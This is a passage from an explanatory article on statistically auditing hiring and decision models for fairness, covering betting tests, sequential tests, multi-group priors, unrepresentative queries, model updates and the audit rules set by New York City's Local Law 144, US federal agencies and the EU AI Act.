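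With rates of 60% and 40%, the man alone gets an invitation in 36% of pairs and the woman alone in 16%. With the best constant stake, 0.38, wealth grows by about 4% per pair and typically reaches $20 after about 76 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance and would usually need more pairs. The method can also test a tolerance ε. The auditor splits the money between two gamblers, one betting that the gap exceeds ε in men's favour and the other that it exceeds ε in women's favour, and stops when either has multiplied their share by 40.

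Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated permutation tests without a correction raised far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level after each batch controlled the false alarms but usually made detection slower than with the betting test. The comparison did not include Bayes factors.

The betting test's main limitation is that it can find a violation but can't clear a model. The gambler's balance may be low because the model is fair or because the audit has been short, so the auditor needs another method to clear a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test with three outcomes. The test divides the highest likelihood of the data under any gap above 5 points by the highest likelihood under any gap up to 5 points. It reports a violation if the logarithm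 of this ratio reaches 2.77, clears the model if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise continues for up to 4,000 queries.

On a model for the Adult data with a 17-point gap in selection rates, the test found the violation in all 20 runs, after 191 queries on average. On a Californian census model with a 9-point gap, it needed 2,349 queries on average and was inconclusive in a quarter of the runs. For equal opportunity on the Adult data, where the gap was 7.5 points, 80% of runs were inconclusive. A fixed-size audit reached the correct verdict in all of those runs, but this was guaranteed because it queried all 3,362 people in the pool and the researchers defined the correct answer as the gap in that pool.

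Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their two cut-offs do not guarantee particular error rates. Their results still give a realistic idea of how many queries an audit needs. A gap far from the tolerance takes a few hundred queries to establish, but one near it may still be undecided after thousands.

### Testing many groups

Suppose an auditor compares each of 20 small ethnic groups with everyone else and gets an R of 14.1 for one group and 0.3 for each of the others. If the auditor assigns every group prior odds of 1:1, the probability of dependence for the first group is 0.93. But applying those odds independently to each group also implies a prior probability of less than one in a million that the model treats all 20 groups fairly.

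A better prior leaves the share of groups with dependence unknown. Call this share θ and give it a uniform prior. If the comparisons are separate, the probability of all the data given θ is proportional to the product, over the groups, of

1 − θ + θ × R for that group.

Averaging over θ gives a 0.51 probability of dependence for the group with R = 14.1, because the results for the other 19 groups suggest that dependence is rare for this model. An auditor with a threshold of 0.8 should therefore collect more data on that group before accusing anyone. If all 20 groups had an R of 14.1, the probability for each would rise to 0.996.

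*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines the violation for many groups as the largest gap between any two of them. This definition works for true rates, but reporting only the largest gap exaggerates differences when the rates are raw estimates from small groups. With 24 groups of 20 people each and a true rate of 50% in every group, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 44 points on average.

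### Unrepresentative queries and updated models

An auditor who queries a model directly has to choose which people to ask it about. If those people differ from the model's real applicants, the result can be wrong even with unlimited queries. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian census data to predict high incomes, then measured its selection-rate gap between the sexes using the populations of other US states. The true gap was 1 point, but the estimates were off by about 13 points on average.

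More queries would make this worse. If the auditor's population had a gap of 14 points and selection rates near 50%, 1,000 queries would typically give an R of about 2,000 and a posterior probability of dependence near 1. That posterior would be correct for the population in the queries, but not for the people the model is used on.

Weighting can correct the problem if the auditor knows the make-up of the real applicant pool. If 20% of real applicants have a licence but half of the queries describe licence holders, each query about a licence holder should count 0.4 times and each of the other queries 1.6 times. Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their bets, which slows detection.

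Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the company supply the data instead, either as synthetic records or as real records with some values randomly changed to protect privacy. This would remove the population error if the company is honest. Random changes to sex and decisions act like label errors, but the auditor knows their rate and can correct for them. The larger risk is that the company chooses and processes the records, so a dishonest company could introduce an error that is worse than the population error and that the auditor cannot see.

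Updates create a similar problem over time. Suppose a model invites 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The developer then updates it, and the new version invites 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. R for the new version alone is 14.1, but pooling both versions gives about 0.13, which favours independence. The auditor should record the model version with every decision and test each version separately. The betting test's false-alarm limit still holds if the model changes but stays fair, and the test will eventually detect a gap that appears and persists.

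*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines which updates would leave an audit's result unchanged. The developer tells the auditor what kind of model it might switch to, and the auditor looks for models of that kind with the same selection-rate gap as the current one. This could let a developer make approved changes without a new audit each time, if the population stays the same.

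However, Ajarra and Basu measure the absolute gap, so an update that turned a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women would count as preserving it. Their work on many groups avoids this by using a signed gap. In that work, they also consider a developer who changes the model's answers to hide bias from the auditor. An auditor should therefore compare the model's answers to queries with the decisions that real applicants received.

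### What the law asks auditors to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023 require auditors to calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. They calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and report how many people were left out because their group was unknown. The rules set no passing ratio and require no uncertainty interval or posterior probability.

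OPM's removal of the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations took effect on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. NT Lakis expects the removal to have a limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines, but the National Law Review describes that plan as a statement of intent, not a change in existing law.

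Other federal agencies have gone further in withdrawing from disparate impact. The Education Department will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in August 2026, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The FTC argued that cases without specific discriminatory intent exceed its authority.

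The Justice Department's June opinion would limit liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", as quoted by Knappenberger (2026) in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The posterior probability of dependence does not measure that likelihood, because a model that screens for career breaks could have a posterior of 0.99 for dependence without anyone having intended to exclude women. The opinion also calls for proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. A table of decisions and groups is not enough to prove either.

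In Europe, the AI Act imposes risk-management and transparency duties on high-risk systems but prescribes no fairness statistic. None of these rules makes a posterior probability of dependence a legal standard. The closest parallel is the standard of proof in US civil cases, "more likely than not", which resembles a threshold of 0.5 and would suit an auditor who considered falsely finding dependence and missing it equally serious. However, that standard applies to each element of a legal claim, not to a statistical association alone. An auditor should calculate whatever ratio the applicable rule requires and report the probability of material dependence with it, as evidence of how far the ratio can be trusted.
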